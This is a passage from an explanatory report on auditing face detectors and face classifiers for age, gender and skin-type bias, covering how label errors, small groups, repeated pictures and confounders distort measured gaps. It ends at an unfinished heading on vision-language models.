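Most of these differences were small, but the age differences were often much larger. On MIAP, the odds ratio between middle-aged and older people was 3.34 for YOLO5Face and 2.85 for MogFace, but only 1.10 for TinaFace.

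The November version by Dooley and colleagues brought Casual Conversations back and tested all six detectors on all four datasets, which gave 24 combinations. The detectors were less stable for men in 19 combinations and for women in four, and one showed no difference. All six detectors were less stable for darker-skinned people, and all except YOLO5Face were less stable in dim light. The gap between skin types disappeared in dim frames.

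The oldest group did worst in every combination, according to the November version. The January paper had found one exception, Google's detector on MIAP.

In November the researchers found no systematic difference in bias between commercial and academic detectors. In January they had concluded that commercial detectors were always at least as biased as an academic one, but they had compared each commercial detector with whichever of three academic detectors was least biased on each dataset, which favored the academic side.

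### Which findings recur across datasets?

In all four datasets, the detectors performed worse on the oldest group than on the youngest. This result has the broadest support because the age labels came from observers, participants and a model, and errors in one dataset's labels could not easily produce the same result in the other three. The size of the gap is much less certain, since it depends on the detector and on which younger group the auditor chooses for comparison.

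The gender result appears in Adience and MIAP, where observers labelled gender, and in Casual Conversations, where participants reported their own. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on whether the labels are perceived or self-reported. The November version states that third parties supplied all the gender labels, but elsewhere it describes those in Casual Conversations as self-identified. UTKFace showed the smallest gender gaps. Its labels began as a model's estimates, but its pictures also differ from those in the other datasets, so the labels may not be the reason.

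The results for skin type and lighting come from Casual Conversations alone. Six detectors agreed about skin type, but they all processed the same frames with the same labels, so a problem with either would have affected every detector. UTKFace's race labels don't clearly support the skin-type result. In the 2021 results, the odds of error were more than 10% higher for Black people aged 19 to 45 than for White people of that age. Among those aged 18 and under, the odds were about 27% lower for Black people, though this group had only 290 pictures. The January paper did not use the race labels because its authors did not consider them part of an acceptable framework of race, ethnicity or skin type.

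### What limits do the researchers acknowledge?

Dooley and colleagues did not investigate causes, and they had no information about how the companies had trained their detectors. They tested only 15 artificial corruptions, so the results do not cover different cameras or pictures altered to fool a detector. They describe their comparisons across datasets as qualitative because they ran the statistical tests on each dataset separately.

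The averages also give every corruption equal weight, so frost counts as much as JPEG compression toward a detector's score, even though frost never affects a phone camera used indoors. To learn how its own product would perform, a company would have to weight the corruptions by how often they occur in use.

The researchers were surprised to find more errors on men, since earlier audits of face recognition had found more on women. They suggest that women's hair may make the whole head larger in the picture, but they had no head-size measurements to test this. Another possible cause is baldness, which Xiang and colleagues linked to RetinaFace's errors on men. Baldness could also explain why the gap between men and women on Casual Conversations grew with age, but that dataset has no labels for hair.

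### Do audits with real face boxes agree?

For *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues drew the rectangles around faces by hand, so they could measure how many faces a detector found. They collected 1,200 openly licensed pictures from the internet and tested four detectors on 200 of them. The table shows the share of faces each detector found, where a face counts as found if the detector's rectangle and the hand-drawn one have an overlap of at least 0.5.

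| Detector | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| BlazeFace | 70.9% | 62.1% |
| DSFD | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| RetinaFace | 90.6% | 85.8% |

All four detectors found men's faces less often than women's, which matches the four-dataset audit. The percentages imply that the test included only 117 women and 169 men, so RetinaFace's gap between the two could easily be due to chance, but MTCNN's is too large for that. Training MTCNN further on equal numbers of men and women made it more accurate but did not close its gap.

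The hand-drawn rectangles may have caused part of the difference. Mittal and colleagues found that DSFD and RetinaFace had detected many of the faces counted as missed, but had drawn tighter rectangles than the annotators. If an annotator's rectangle measures 40 by 50 pixels and the detector's measures 28 by 34 and lies inside it, the overlap is only 0.48, and a correct detection counts as a miss. This affected small faces most, and the researchers give an example in which the small faces belonged to men.

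The most recent evidence on skin colour comes from Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*. They added labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a standard collection for training and testing face detectors, in which faces were already marked with rectangles. When they trained the YOLOv5 detector on these images, it found Black people's faces notably less often than those of other groups. Leaving Black people out of the training data also increased the differences between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group did.

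This supports the finding on darker skin with different pictures and a direct measure of missed faces, although perceived ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin colour. One person assigned all the labels, and about 71% of the dataset is labelled White. Moussi and colleagues also removed every image with a very blurred, very small or mostly hidden face, because such faces might be more common in some groups and distort the comparison. Their result therefore applies to fairly clear pictures, whereas Dooley and colleagues tested degraded ones.

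## How much do wrong labels change a measured gap?

Wrong labels usually make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is, because each recorded group contains some people from the other. This holds only if the people with wrong labels are typical of their true group. If whatever caused the labelling errors also causes errors in the software, the measured gap can be too large or reversed.

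### The basic formula

Suppose a face detector misses 15% of women and 5% of men, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor sees only who is recorded as a woman or a man. The purity of each recorded group is the share of its members who truly belong to it, here 90% for both. Suppose also that the detector misses mislabelled women as often as other women, and mislabelled men as often as other men. The auditor then measures:

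recorded women: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14%

recorded men: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

The 10-point gap has shrunk to 8. For any two groups A and B with true error rates a and b and purities p and q:

measured rate for A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

measured rate for B = q × b + (1 − q) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) derives the same factor as part of a method for training fair classifiers on unreliable group labels. If the two purities add up to 1, the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap, because the labels contain no information about group membership. If they add up to more than 1, wrong labels of this kind can shrink a gap between two groups but cannot create or reverse one.

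With three or more groups, wrong labels can create a gap between two groups that have the same error rate. Suppose software errs on 5% of White people, 5% of Indian people and 25% of people in UTKFace's "Others" category. If a tenth of the faces labelled "Indian" belong under "Others", the measured rate for "Indian" faces is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. The auditor then finds a false two-point gap between White and Indian people.

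### Why small groups suffer most

A small group's purity can be much lower than the labeller's accuracy. Suppose 100 people in a test set of 2,000 belong to a small group, and 5% of all labels are flipped at random. The small group loses 5 members and gains 95 of the other 1,900 people. Only half of the 190 people now recorded in it belong there, although 95% of all labels are correct. The large group's purity is still 99.7%, so the formula gives a factor of 0.5 + 0.997 − 1, or about 0.5.

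The table shows how a true gap of 10 points would appear with 5% of labels flipped.

| Small group's true share of the test set | Purity of the small group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.0 points |
| 20% | 83% | 8.1 points |
| 10% | 68% | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 1% | 16% | 1.6 points |

MIAP's oldest age group is at risk because it is much smaller than the middle group. The dataset has 233,674 boxes labelled "middle" and only 9,023 labelled "older". If annotators had labelled 2% of middle-aged people "older", about 4,800 of the "older" labels would be wrong. Nobody has measured the actual rate, but the instructions told annotators to choose the older group when unsure.

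### When the same faces confuse the labeller and the software

Suppose a detector misses people with long hair more often because the hair often hides part of the face. Suppose labellers also tend to label people with long hair as women and people with short hair as men. In a test on 100 women and 100 men, they label ten long-haired men as women and ten short-haired women as men. The detector misses six of those ten men and none of those ten women.

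The purities are again 90%, but the mislabelling moves six errors from the men's total to the women's. The table shows the effect for three detectors.

| | True errors, women | True errors, men | Measured errors, women | Measured errors, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap inflated | 14 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Gap invented | 10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Gap reversed | 10 | 14 | 16 | 8 |

In the last row, the detector is worse at finding men, but the auditor would report that it is worse at finding women.

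Wrong labels can also hide part of a gap when the same images are hard for both the labellers and the detector, as blurred ones are. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men, and labellers mark ten blurred women as men and ten blurred men as women. If the detector misses eight of those women and five of those men, the auditor counts 17 misses for women and 13 for men. The measured gap is then 4 points instead of the true 10, while the formula predicts 8.

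### Evidence from lending and insurance

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for a credit card or car loan their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an invented example to show how this can exaggerate a gap. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points.

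An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group measures a gap of 100 points. Both recorded groups have a purity of 70%, so the formula would have predicted a gap of 16 points. The formula fails here because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the lender's decision.

Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. They assigned applicants a race only when one group's share of the local population exceeded a threshold. This overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and higher thresholds tended to overstate them more. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in areas where their own group predominated than elsewhere, so the applicants who were assigned a race did not represent their groups. A face dataset could have a similar problem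 if its makers discard everyone whose group is not obvious.

The researchers also tried counting each applicant fractionally, for example as 70% White and 30% Black. This understated the gaps.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters to separate the two effects of wrong labels. It matched each voter to the average car insurance price for their postcode, age and gender. Of the voters whom software recorded as Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, and of those it recorded as White, 86.1% had reported being White.

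| Black–White difference in monthly price | |
|---|---|
| Using self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Predicted if wrong labels only mixed the groups | $1.71 |
| Actually measured with inferred race | $3.42 |

The two-group formula gives $1.59, close to the $1.71 that Xin and colleagues calculated with all five of their racial groups. But the measured difference was twice as large, because location affected both the inferred race and the price. A White resident of a mostly Black area was more likely to be recorded as Black, and also paid that area's price. After adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

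In other studies, the measured gaps were too small. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a comparison on small-business loans in which the approval gap was 1.4 points when race was estimated from names and addresses, and 2.3 points when it was estimated from images. Both sets of labels were estimates, so the true gap is unknown. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Zhu, Yao and colleagues inferred race from surnames in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The inferred labels made disparities of more than 0.10 appear to be only 0.02, and made the less fair of two types of model look fairer.

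More accurate labels do not necessarily give a more accurate gap. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) used seven models to infer gender in a US census dataset, then used the inferred labels to measure the gender gap in how well an income classifier identified high earners. The true gap was 11.5 points. The seven models were right about gender for 83% to 84% of people, but the measured gaps ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The least accurate model gave a gap of 12.0 points, which was closer to the true gap than the 12.4 points from the most accurate model.

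### Why gender classification is different

Gender classification uses the same label to group people and to score the classifier, so a perfect classifier appears to have a 10% error rate when 10% of the labels are wrong. Its apparent error rate for each recorded gender is 1 minus that group's purity. Suppose the small group in the earlier test of 2,000 people consists of women, and 5% of the gender labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would appear to misclassify 50% of the people labelled as women and 0.3% of those labelled as men. The wrong labels would create a false gap of almost 50 points, whereas in face detection they shrank the real one.

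For an imperfect classifier, the auditor counts an error whenever either the classifier or the label is wrong, but not both. If c is the classifier's true error rate, e is the share of wrong labels and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated:

measured error = c + e − 2 × c × e

If a binary classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the labels are wrong 10% of the time, the measured error rate would be 14%, assuming the two sets of errors are independent. If the classifier and the labels are wrong on the same images, the measured error rate can instead be far too low.

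An auditor who groups people by skin type faces the same problem. If the gender labels are wrong for 10% of darker-skinned people and 2% of lighter-skinned people, a perfect gender classifier will seem 8 points less accurate for darker-skinned people. In age estimation, if the labels overstate one group's age by two years, a perfect estimator's results for that group will seem two years too low.

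In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong answers in data on income, employment, credit and online comments. They kept each model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the correct answers in its test set, without changing the group labels. They measured calibration error, the difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In the income task, flipping 10% of the answers changed this error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

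Part of that difference may be due to chance, since a few flipped labels matter more in a small sample. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that real label errors may do less harm than random flips. But real errors may also be more common in one group, which their experiment did not simulate.

### How can an auditor correct for wrong labels?

The simplest correction is to relabel a random sample from each of the two recorded groups, estimate the proportion of each group that is correctly labelled (p and q), and divide the measured gap by (p + q − 1). If both proportions are 90%, a measured gap of 8 points becomes 10. This assumes that the new labels are right and that labelling errors are unrelated to the software's errors. The first assumption is hard to meet for Adience and UTKFace if the auditor wants to know how people describe themselves, because new observers can only add more impressions.

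The correction is also imprecise for small groups. Suppose an auditor relabels 100 people recorded in a small group and finds that 50 belong there. The true share of the group's members who belong could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a measured gap of 5 points could mean a true gap of about 8 to 13 points. Sampling error in the measured gap would widen that range further.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this method on English and German footballers from a video game, whose nationality they inferred from their names. The uncorrected gap was off by 8.3 points on average, and correcting it with 250 players of known nationality reduced the error to 4.6 points. In the census data, where mistakes about gender were related to the income classifier's results, the correction made the gap less accurate. In the North Carolina data, dividing by the formula's factor of 0.6 would raise the measured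 difference from $3.42 to $5.70, which is more than twice the true difference.

An auditor can avoid assuming that label mistakes are unrelated to the software's errors by relabeling the people the software got wrong separately from those it got right. In the invented-gap example above, the auditor would recheck all 20 errors and find that ten involved women and ten involved men. A random sample of the other 180 people would then show roughly how many women and men the test contained. This takes more work but requires only that the new labels are right and the sample is random.

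Zhu and colleagues propose a method that needs no trusted labels and instead works out how often each of three imperfect sets of labels is wrong from how often they agree. It allows for mistakes that labellers share with the software, but its basic form assumes that the three sets do not share mistakes with each other. Three annotators who all mistake long-haired men for women would break this assumption. Combining UTKFace's gender labels with Taner Danışman's corrected version would also break it, because the corrected version probably retains some of the original mistakes.

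Software can also search for suspicious labels. For image segmentation, in which software outlines objects in images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a way to check whether suspected label errors are concentrated in one group. The paper advises treating the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong.

If relabelling is impossible, an auditor can still assume what share of the labels are correct and report the range of gaps consistent with that share. Suppose the software makes 16 errors on 100 people labelled as women and 4 on 100 people labelled as men, and ten labels in each group are wrong. The true error rate for women could then be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for men to 20 points higher, depending on which people are mislabelled. Collecting more pictures with equally unreliable labels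 would not narrow this range.

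## How does a dataset's make-up limit what an audit can show?

Even if every label were right, an audit could mislead because of who is in the dataset. A group may be too small, or may consist of the same few people photographed many times. Groups can also differ in hairstyle, lighting or age, not just in the attribute the auditor wants to study.

### How precise is an error rate from a small group?

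A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the auditor repeated the test on many new samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true error rate. The simplest formula, for an observed error rate p in a group of n people, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula works badly when errors are rare. If the software makes no mistakes on 100 people, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if it could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is:

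[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| People in the group | Errors | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 8.6% to 11.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.3% |

Fifteen times as many people make the interval only about four times narrower, because its width depends on the square root of n.

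The gap between two groups' error rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates could be off. If software errs on 10% of one group and 15% of another, and each group has 100 people, the second group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points lower than the first's to 14 points higher. With 1,500 people in each group, the range narrows to about 2.6 to 7.4 points higher.

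Many intersectional groups in the four datasets are much smaller than 100. Dooley and colleagues found that UTKFace's "Others" race category has only five pictures of men aged 65 or over and ten of women in that age group. A detector that found the face in all five pictures of men could still have a true miss rate of more than 40% for that group.

### How much do repeated pictures of the same people add?

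The formulas above assume that each result is independent of the others. Fifteen videos of one person are not independent, because a beard or an unusual face shape that confuses the software in one will probably confuse it in the next. Researchers who study pupils in classes or patients in clinics have the same problem, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which the paper calls the design effect:

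design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of pictures per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. If r is 0, a failure on one picture of someone doesn't help predict the result on another. If r is 1, the software is either right on every picture of that person or wrong on every one. The effective sample size is the total number of pictures divided by the design effect, which gives the number of independent observations that would carry as much information.

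The first version of Casual Conversations has about 15 videos per person. If the correlation between results for videos of the same person (r) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the 45,186 videos carry as much information as about 5,600 independent ones. The second version has fewer videos but more people.

| Correlation r | Effective size, version 1 | Effective size, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
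| 0 | 45,186 | 26,467 |
| 0.1 | 18,800 | 19,200 |
| 0.5 | 5,600 | 9,200 |
| 1 | 3,011 | 5,567 |

The smaller collection is therefore more informative if r is above about 0.1. In the bottom row, only the number of people matters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for medical surveys, where the effective sample size falls towards the number of clinics.

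Eidinger and colleagues list 442 faces of men aged 60 and over in Adience. If software erred on 10% of them, treating the faces as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5% to 13%. But at the dataset's average of about 12 pictures per person, the faces would belong to about 38 men. If the correlation (r) between errors on pictures of the same man is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 70, and the interval widens to about 5% to 19%.

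In an extreme case, only two participants in Casual Conversations chose "Other", by Dooley and colleagues' count. The three commercial detectors had an error rate of 4.9% on them, against 8.9% for women. With 15 videos per person and 75 corrupted copies of one frame from each video, the three detectors produced 6,750 results for these two people. Treating those results as independent would give a seemingly precise interval of 4.4% to 5.4%, but the detectors could have almost any error rate on the next two people who choose "Other".

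In the audit's statistical model, the category "Other" contains 64 people, of whom two chose that label and 62 had no recorded gender. This group has 21% higher odds of error than women in the model, which a reader might mistake for a finding about non-binary people.

The same problem affects the audit's main results. Its model for Casual Conversations uses 4,889,232 results from at most 3,011 people, or about 1,600 per person, so even a small r has a large effect. For skin type, the estimated difference is 26.5 times its standard error, and a ratio of about 2 is enough for statistical significance. Dividing 26.5 by the square root of the design effect brings it below 2 if r exceeds about 0.11. The difference for gender loses significance if r exceeds about 0.2, while the effect of dim lighting would remain significant even if r were 1. Nobody has published r for this audit, so its evidence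 on lighting is much firmer than its evidence on skin type.

An auditor can avoid guessing r by calculating the interval from differences between people instead of between pictures. This requires identity labels, which UTKFace lacks.

Face verification needs a further correction because each test compares two pictures, and each picture appears in many tests. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five pictures each, which gives 30,625 pairs of pictures of different people. A Wilson interval that treated these pairs as independent was far too narrow and could make one algorithm look worse than the other. Two resampling methods common in face recognition research could also produce this false difference. They recommend a Wilson interval adjusted for the repeated use of pictures,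 the only method they tested that stayed reliable even when errors were rare.

### Did three people distort the gender results for darker skin?

A very small group can also distort the results for everyone else. Hazirbas and colleagues tested three gender classifiers on Casual Conversations and reported that their precision was more than 20% lower on skin Types V and VI. Precision for a category such as "female" is the share of people the software labels female who are female. Researchers often average the precision for each category to get a single number.

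The classifiers never output "Other", so the precision for that category may have been counted as zero. LightFace's average precision for Type II is 62.39% over two categories. Adding a third category with a precision of zero would reduce that average to 62.39 × 2/3 = 41.6%, even if the classifier made no additional mistakes. LightFace's published figure for Type V is 41.90%. The reported drop could therefore come from the way the researchers averaged, if the few people who chose "Other" had Types V and VI.

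This simple version does not fit the rest of the table. If the overall figure of 44.12% were an average over three categories, the average over two would be 66.2%. That is higher than LightFace's score on any of the six skin types, after adjusting Types V and VI in the same way. The other two classifiers' scores show the same mismatch.

A slightly different explanation fits better. Hazirbas and colleagues may have counted the dataset's "N/A" gender category as zero for every skin type, and "Other" as zero only for skin types where someone had chosen it. Some averages would then cover three categories and others four. The table gives the published percentages, followed by LightFace's precision for men and women alone under this assumption.

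| Group | Levi and Hassner | LMTCNN | LightFace | Assumed categories | LightFace, men and women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 39.42 | 41.56 | 44.12 | 4 | 88.2 |
| Type I | 47.51 | 50.38 | 55.73 | 3 | 83.6 |
| Type II | 56.81 | 58.64 | 62.39 | 3 | 93.6 |
| Type III | 55.97 | 58.22 | 61.12 | 3 | 91.7 |
| Type IV | 53.97 | 55.85 | 61.81 | 3 | 92.7 |
| Type V | 35.89 | 38.62 | 41.90 | 4 | 83.8 |
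| Type VI | 35.30 | 39.68 | 41.66 | 4 | 83.3 |
| Age 18–30 | 39.29 | 41.57 | 44.33 | 4 | 88.7 |
| Age 31–45 | 40.65 | 43.14 | 45.40 | 4 | 90.8 |
| Age 46–85 | 54.00 | 56.29 | 59.85 | 3 | 89.8 |

The adjustment also removes an odd jump of more than 14 points between the two younger age groups and the oldest one. The adjusted overall figure falls within the range for the six skin types, as it should. It is also believable for a gender classifier, whereas 44% would be worse than guessing. Amazon's software gave the right gender for 91% of clean pictures from the same dataset.

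If this is what happened, the averaging accounts for about half of the reported drop. LightFace's precision would still be about 9 points lower on Types V and VI than on Types II to IV, and the gaps for the other two classifiers would be 8 and 12 points. Precision would be about as low on Type I as on Types V and VI, so low precision would not be confined to dark skin.

This explanation is a reconstruction. Hazirbas and colleagues do not describe their averaging this way, and another explanation may also fit the numbers. The closest thing to a replication is Dooley and colleagues' test of Amazon's software, which found only 7% higher odds of a gender error for darker-skinned people. That test used different software, mostly corrupted pictures and a different grouping of skin types, so it cannot show whether the reconstruction is right. Rerunning the three classifiers on only the participants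 recorded as male or female would settle the question.

### What else differs between the groups?

A gap between two groups may come from a confounder, another factor that is correlated with group membership. In Casual Conversations, for example, darker-skinned participants appear in dim light more often. Pose, make-up and the source of the pictures can also be confounders.

UTKFace's race groups differ greatly in age. About 33% of the faces labelled Asian belong to people aged 18 or under, compared with 19% of the White faces and 6% of the Black faces, based on Dooley and colleagues' counts and the dataset's totals. About 14% of the White faces belong to people aged 65 or over, compared with 5% of the Black faces. Software that performs worse on children or old people will therefore seem to perform worse on some races.

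*Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models* (Puc, Štruc and Grm) tested age estimators on UTKFace and APPA-REAL, a collection of 7,591 pictures labelled with real ages. The table shows the estimators' average error in years.

| Dataset | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 9.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| APPA-REAL | 7.4 | 8.2 | 7.6 |

An auditor using only UTKFace would conclude that the software estimated Black people's ages more accurately than White people's, while one using only APPA-REAL would conclude the opposite. Puc and colleagues suggest that image quality, pose and lighting matter more than race. Age differences between the groups and errors in UTKFace's age labels could also contribute.

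### Is it skin colour, hair or face shape?

Two studies tried to find out why gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) reassembled a close copy of the *Gender Shades* parliamentary portraits, with 1,204 people. IBM's classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of everyone else. The researchers then lightened or darkened the skin in the pictures without changing the rest of the face.

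Depending on the method, lightening the skin corrected the classifier's result for only five or nine of the 212 darker-skinned women, and darkening it caused mistakes on none or two of the 296 lighter-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin colour by itself has a minimal effect. But the classifier had misclassified only about 35 darker-skinned women before the change, so nine corrections would be about a quarter of its errors on this group. The paper does not report how many women the classifier misclassified only after the change.

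Hair length mattered more. The classifier was correct for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. In these portraits, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women, the accuracy gap would shrink from about 15 points to 11. This estimate is rough because the hair-length figures imply a lower overall accuracy for lighter-skinned women than the paper reports.

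Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures with the hair cropped out. These still did worse on darker-skinned women, in one case scoring 66% against 81%, so hair cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, along with make-up, which is common in the celebrity pictures used for training. But results from classifiers trained without hair cannot show how much IBM's classifier relied on it.

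Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used artificial faces instead. An image generator produced eight versions of each face, combining light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and a more masculine or feminine appearance. Human annotators then labelled every picture, because the generator sometimes changed more than the researchers intended. The researchers removed unrealistic faces, ambiguous faces and children's faces, which left 5,335 pictures.

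Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, one of them on the more racially balanced FairFace. On real parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the artificial faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, and errors depended on gender, age, facial hair, make-up and, for women, hair length. They conclude that developers should add more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, instead of only adding darker-skinned women.

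The two studies agree about skin colour but not about hair. One likely reason is that the artificial faces kept roughly the same shape when their skin colour changed. This test would therefore not reveal whether a classifier has trouble with face shapes that are more common among African women. The generator also had faults that could hide an effect. It tended to add earrings when making a dark-skinned face more feminine, which may have helped the classifiers recognise those faces as women, and it often gave men beards along with longer hair. Researchers at IBM and Amazon, which both sold face-analysis software, ran these studies, so independent repetitions would be useful.

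Neither study disproves the original gap. If the software misclassifies a darker-skinned woman because of her short hair, it still misclassifies her. The cause matters for fixing the software or predicting how well it will work on other people.

Confounding affects face recognition as well. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes the differences in accuracy between women and men to hairstyle, make-up and face shape. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) uses artificial faces to study this task too, with 48,000 pairs of pictures and 555,000 human judgements, including whether two pictures seem to show the same person.

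### What does balancing the groups repair?

Balancing a dataset means including a similar number of people from each group. This makes the groups' error rates about equally precise and stops a large group from dominating the average. The benefit depends on how the auditor balances the dataset. The table assumes a true error rate of about 10% in both groups.

| Group sizes | Margin of error for the gap |
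|---|---|
| 1,900 and 100 | ± 6.0 points |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | ± 2.6 points |
| 100 and 100, after discarding 1,800 people | ± 8.3 points |

Collecting more people from the small group makes a comparison between groups much more precise. Discarding people from the large group makes it less precise. The four-dataset audit capped each group at 1,500 pictures, which did not help small groups such as the five older men labelled "Others".

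Balance on one attribute does not create balance on others. The parliamentary portraits have similar numbers of lighter- and darker-skinned women, but the two groups wear their hair differently. Casual Conversations has similar numbers of people in each pair of skin types, but after the cap, the audit had 1,500 dim frames of darker-skinned men aged 19 to 45 and only 485 of lighter-skinned men that age. An auditor can compare the groups within each kind of lighting, but the samples are then smaller. Balance also does not correct wrong labels, and 15 videos of one person still represent only one person.

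### Do the error rates apply outside the dataset?

None of the four datasets is a random sample of the people who will encounter a particular product. Adience shows Flickr users and the people around them, and the first version of Casual Conversations shows paid US adults. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling similar people and pictures, so even a narrow one does not show how a border camera will perform on travellers.

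If the auditor knows how the product's users differ from the dataset, reweighting can correct for some of the difference:

estimated error = sum of (each group's share of users × its error rate in the dataset)

In the 2021 audit, the error rate on Casual Conversations was 7.8% in bright frames and 12.5% in dim ones. About 29% of the frames were dim, which gives an average of 9.2%. For a doorbell camera that records 60% of its pictures in dim light, the estimated average would be 0.4 × 7.8% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 10.6%.

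When an audit covers several attributes, the auditor needs to know what share of users falls into each combination, such as older darker-skinned women in dim light. Separate totals for each attribute are not enough. The labels must also mean the same thing in the dataset and the company's user data. A company that knows its customers' dates of birth cannot simply match them to Adience's age groups, because observers assigned those groups.

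Reweighting cannot make up for groups that are missing from the dataset, such as children in Casual Conversations. It also assumes that the people in each group resemble the users in that group in every other way that affects errors. A 65-year-old paid to speak to a camera may face it directly, while one at a front door may be looking down and wearing a hat.

Large weights also reduce precision. People aged 60 and over make up about 5% of the Adience pictures with both age and gender labels. If they were 25% of a product's users, each of their pictures would have to count almost five times, and the effective sample size would fall from 16,477 to about 9,300. Accounting for multiple pictures of the same person would reduce it further.

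Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that results from matched artificial faces apply to other populations because they measure how the software responds to an attribute, not how common the attribute is. To predict an error rate for real users, an auditor would still need to know how common each combination of attributes is among those users, and whether the software responds to real faces as it does to artificial ones. A random sample of pictures from the product itself, with correct answers and suitable labels, would give a more direct estimate.

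## What happens when tests of vision-language models reuse these labels?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. It can say whether the person in a portrait wears glasses, but also whether they look trustworthy or should get a job interview. Most audits in earlier sections tested whether software found a face or classified it correctly. With a vision-language model, an auditor can also test whether a person's face changes how the model judges them. "Would you hire this person?" has no correct answer based on a face alone, so the auditor looks for answers that differ between groups, or for confident answers where the model should have declined.

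A test can use demographic labels only to sort people into groups. In gender classification, the label is also the correct answer, and some recent tests of vision-language models still use UTKFace for this task.

### Testing what a model has learned from pictures

Earlier, in 2022, Goyal and colleagues tested models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Similar pictures should get similar numbers. They used three of the four datasets, each for a different purpose.

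| Dataset | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Self-reported gender and age, observers' skin type | Grouping people in both tests |
| MIAP | Observers' gender presentation and age range | Grouping people in the harmful-label test |
| UTKFace | Gender only | Deciding whether a retrieved face counts as a match |

The harmful-label test counted how often a classifier built on these numbers gave a picture of a person a label such as "gorilla" or "prison". The models' ranking depended on the dataset. On Casual Conversations, models trained on unlabelled pictures made the fewest harmful guesses, but on MIAP, models trained on Instagram pictures tended to make the most, including one that had done well on Casual Conversations. The researchers report removing MIAP boxes with unknown gender or age, yet their total of 43,523 includes 14,817 boxes with unknown age.

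In the other test, the researchers took a face from Casual Conversations, retrieved the UTKFace faces that the model represented with the most similar numbers, and counted how many had the same gender label. They chose this method partly to avoid training a gender classifier. For the best model, about 95% of the retrieved faces matched, but the figure was about 10 points lower when the original face was a darker-skinned woman's. The test compares each participant's self-reported gender with UTKFace labels that began as a model's estimates. If UTKFace mislabels Black women as men more often than it mislabels others, even a model that retrieved only women would score lower for darker-skinned women.

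### Gender classification with newer models

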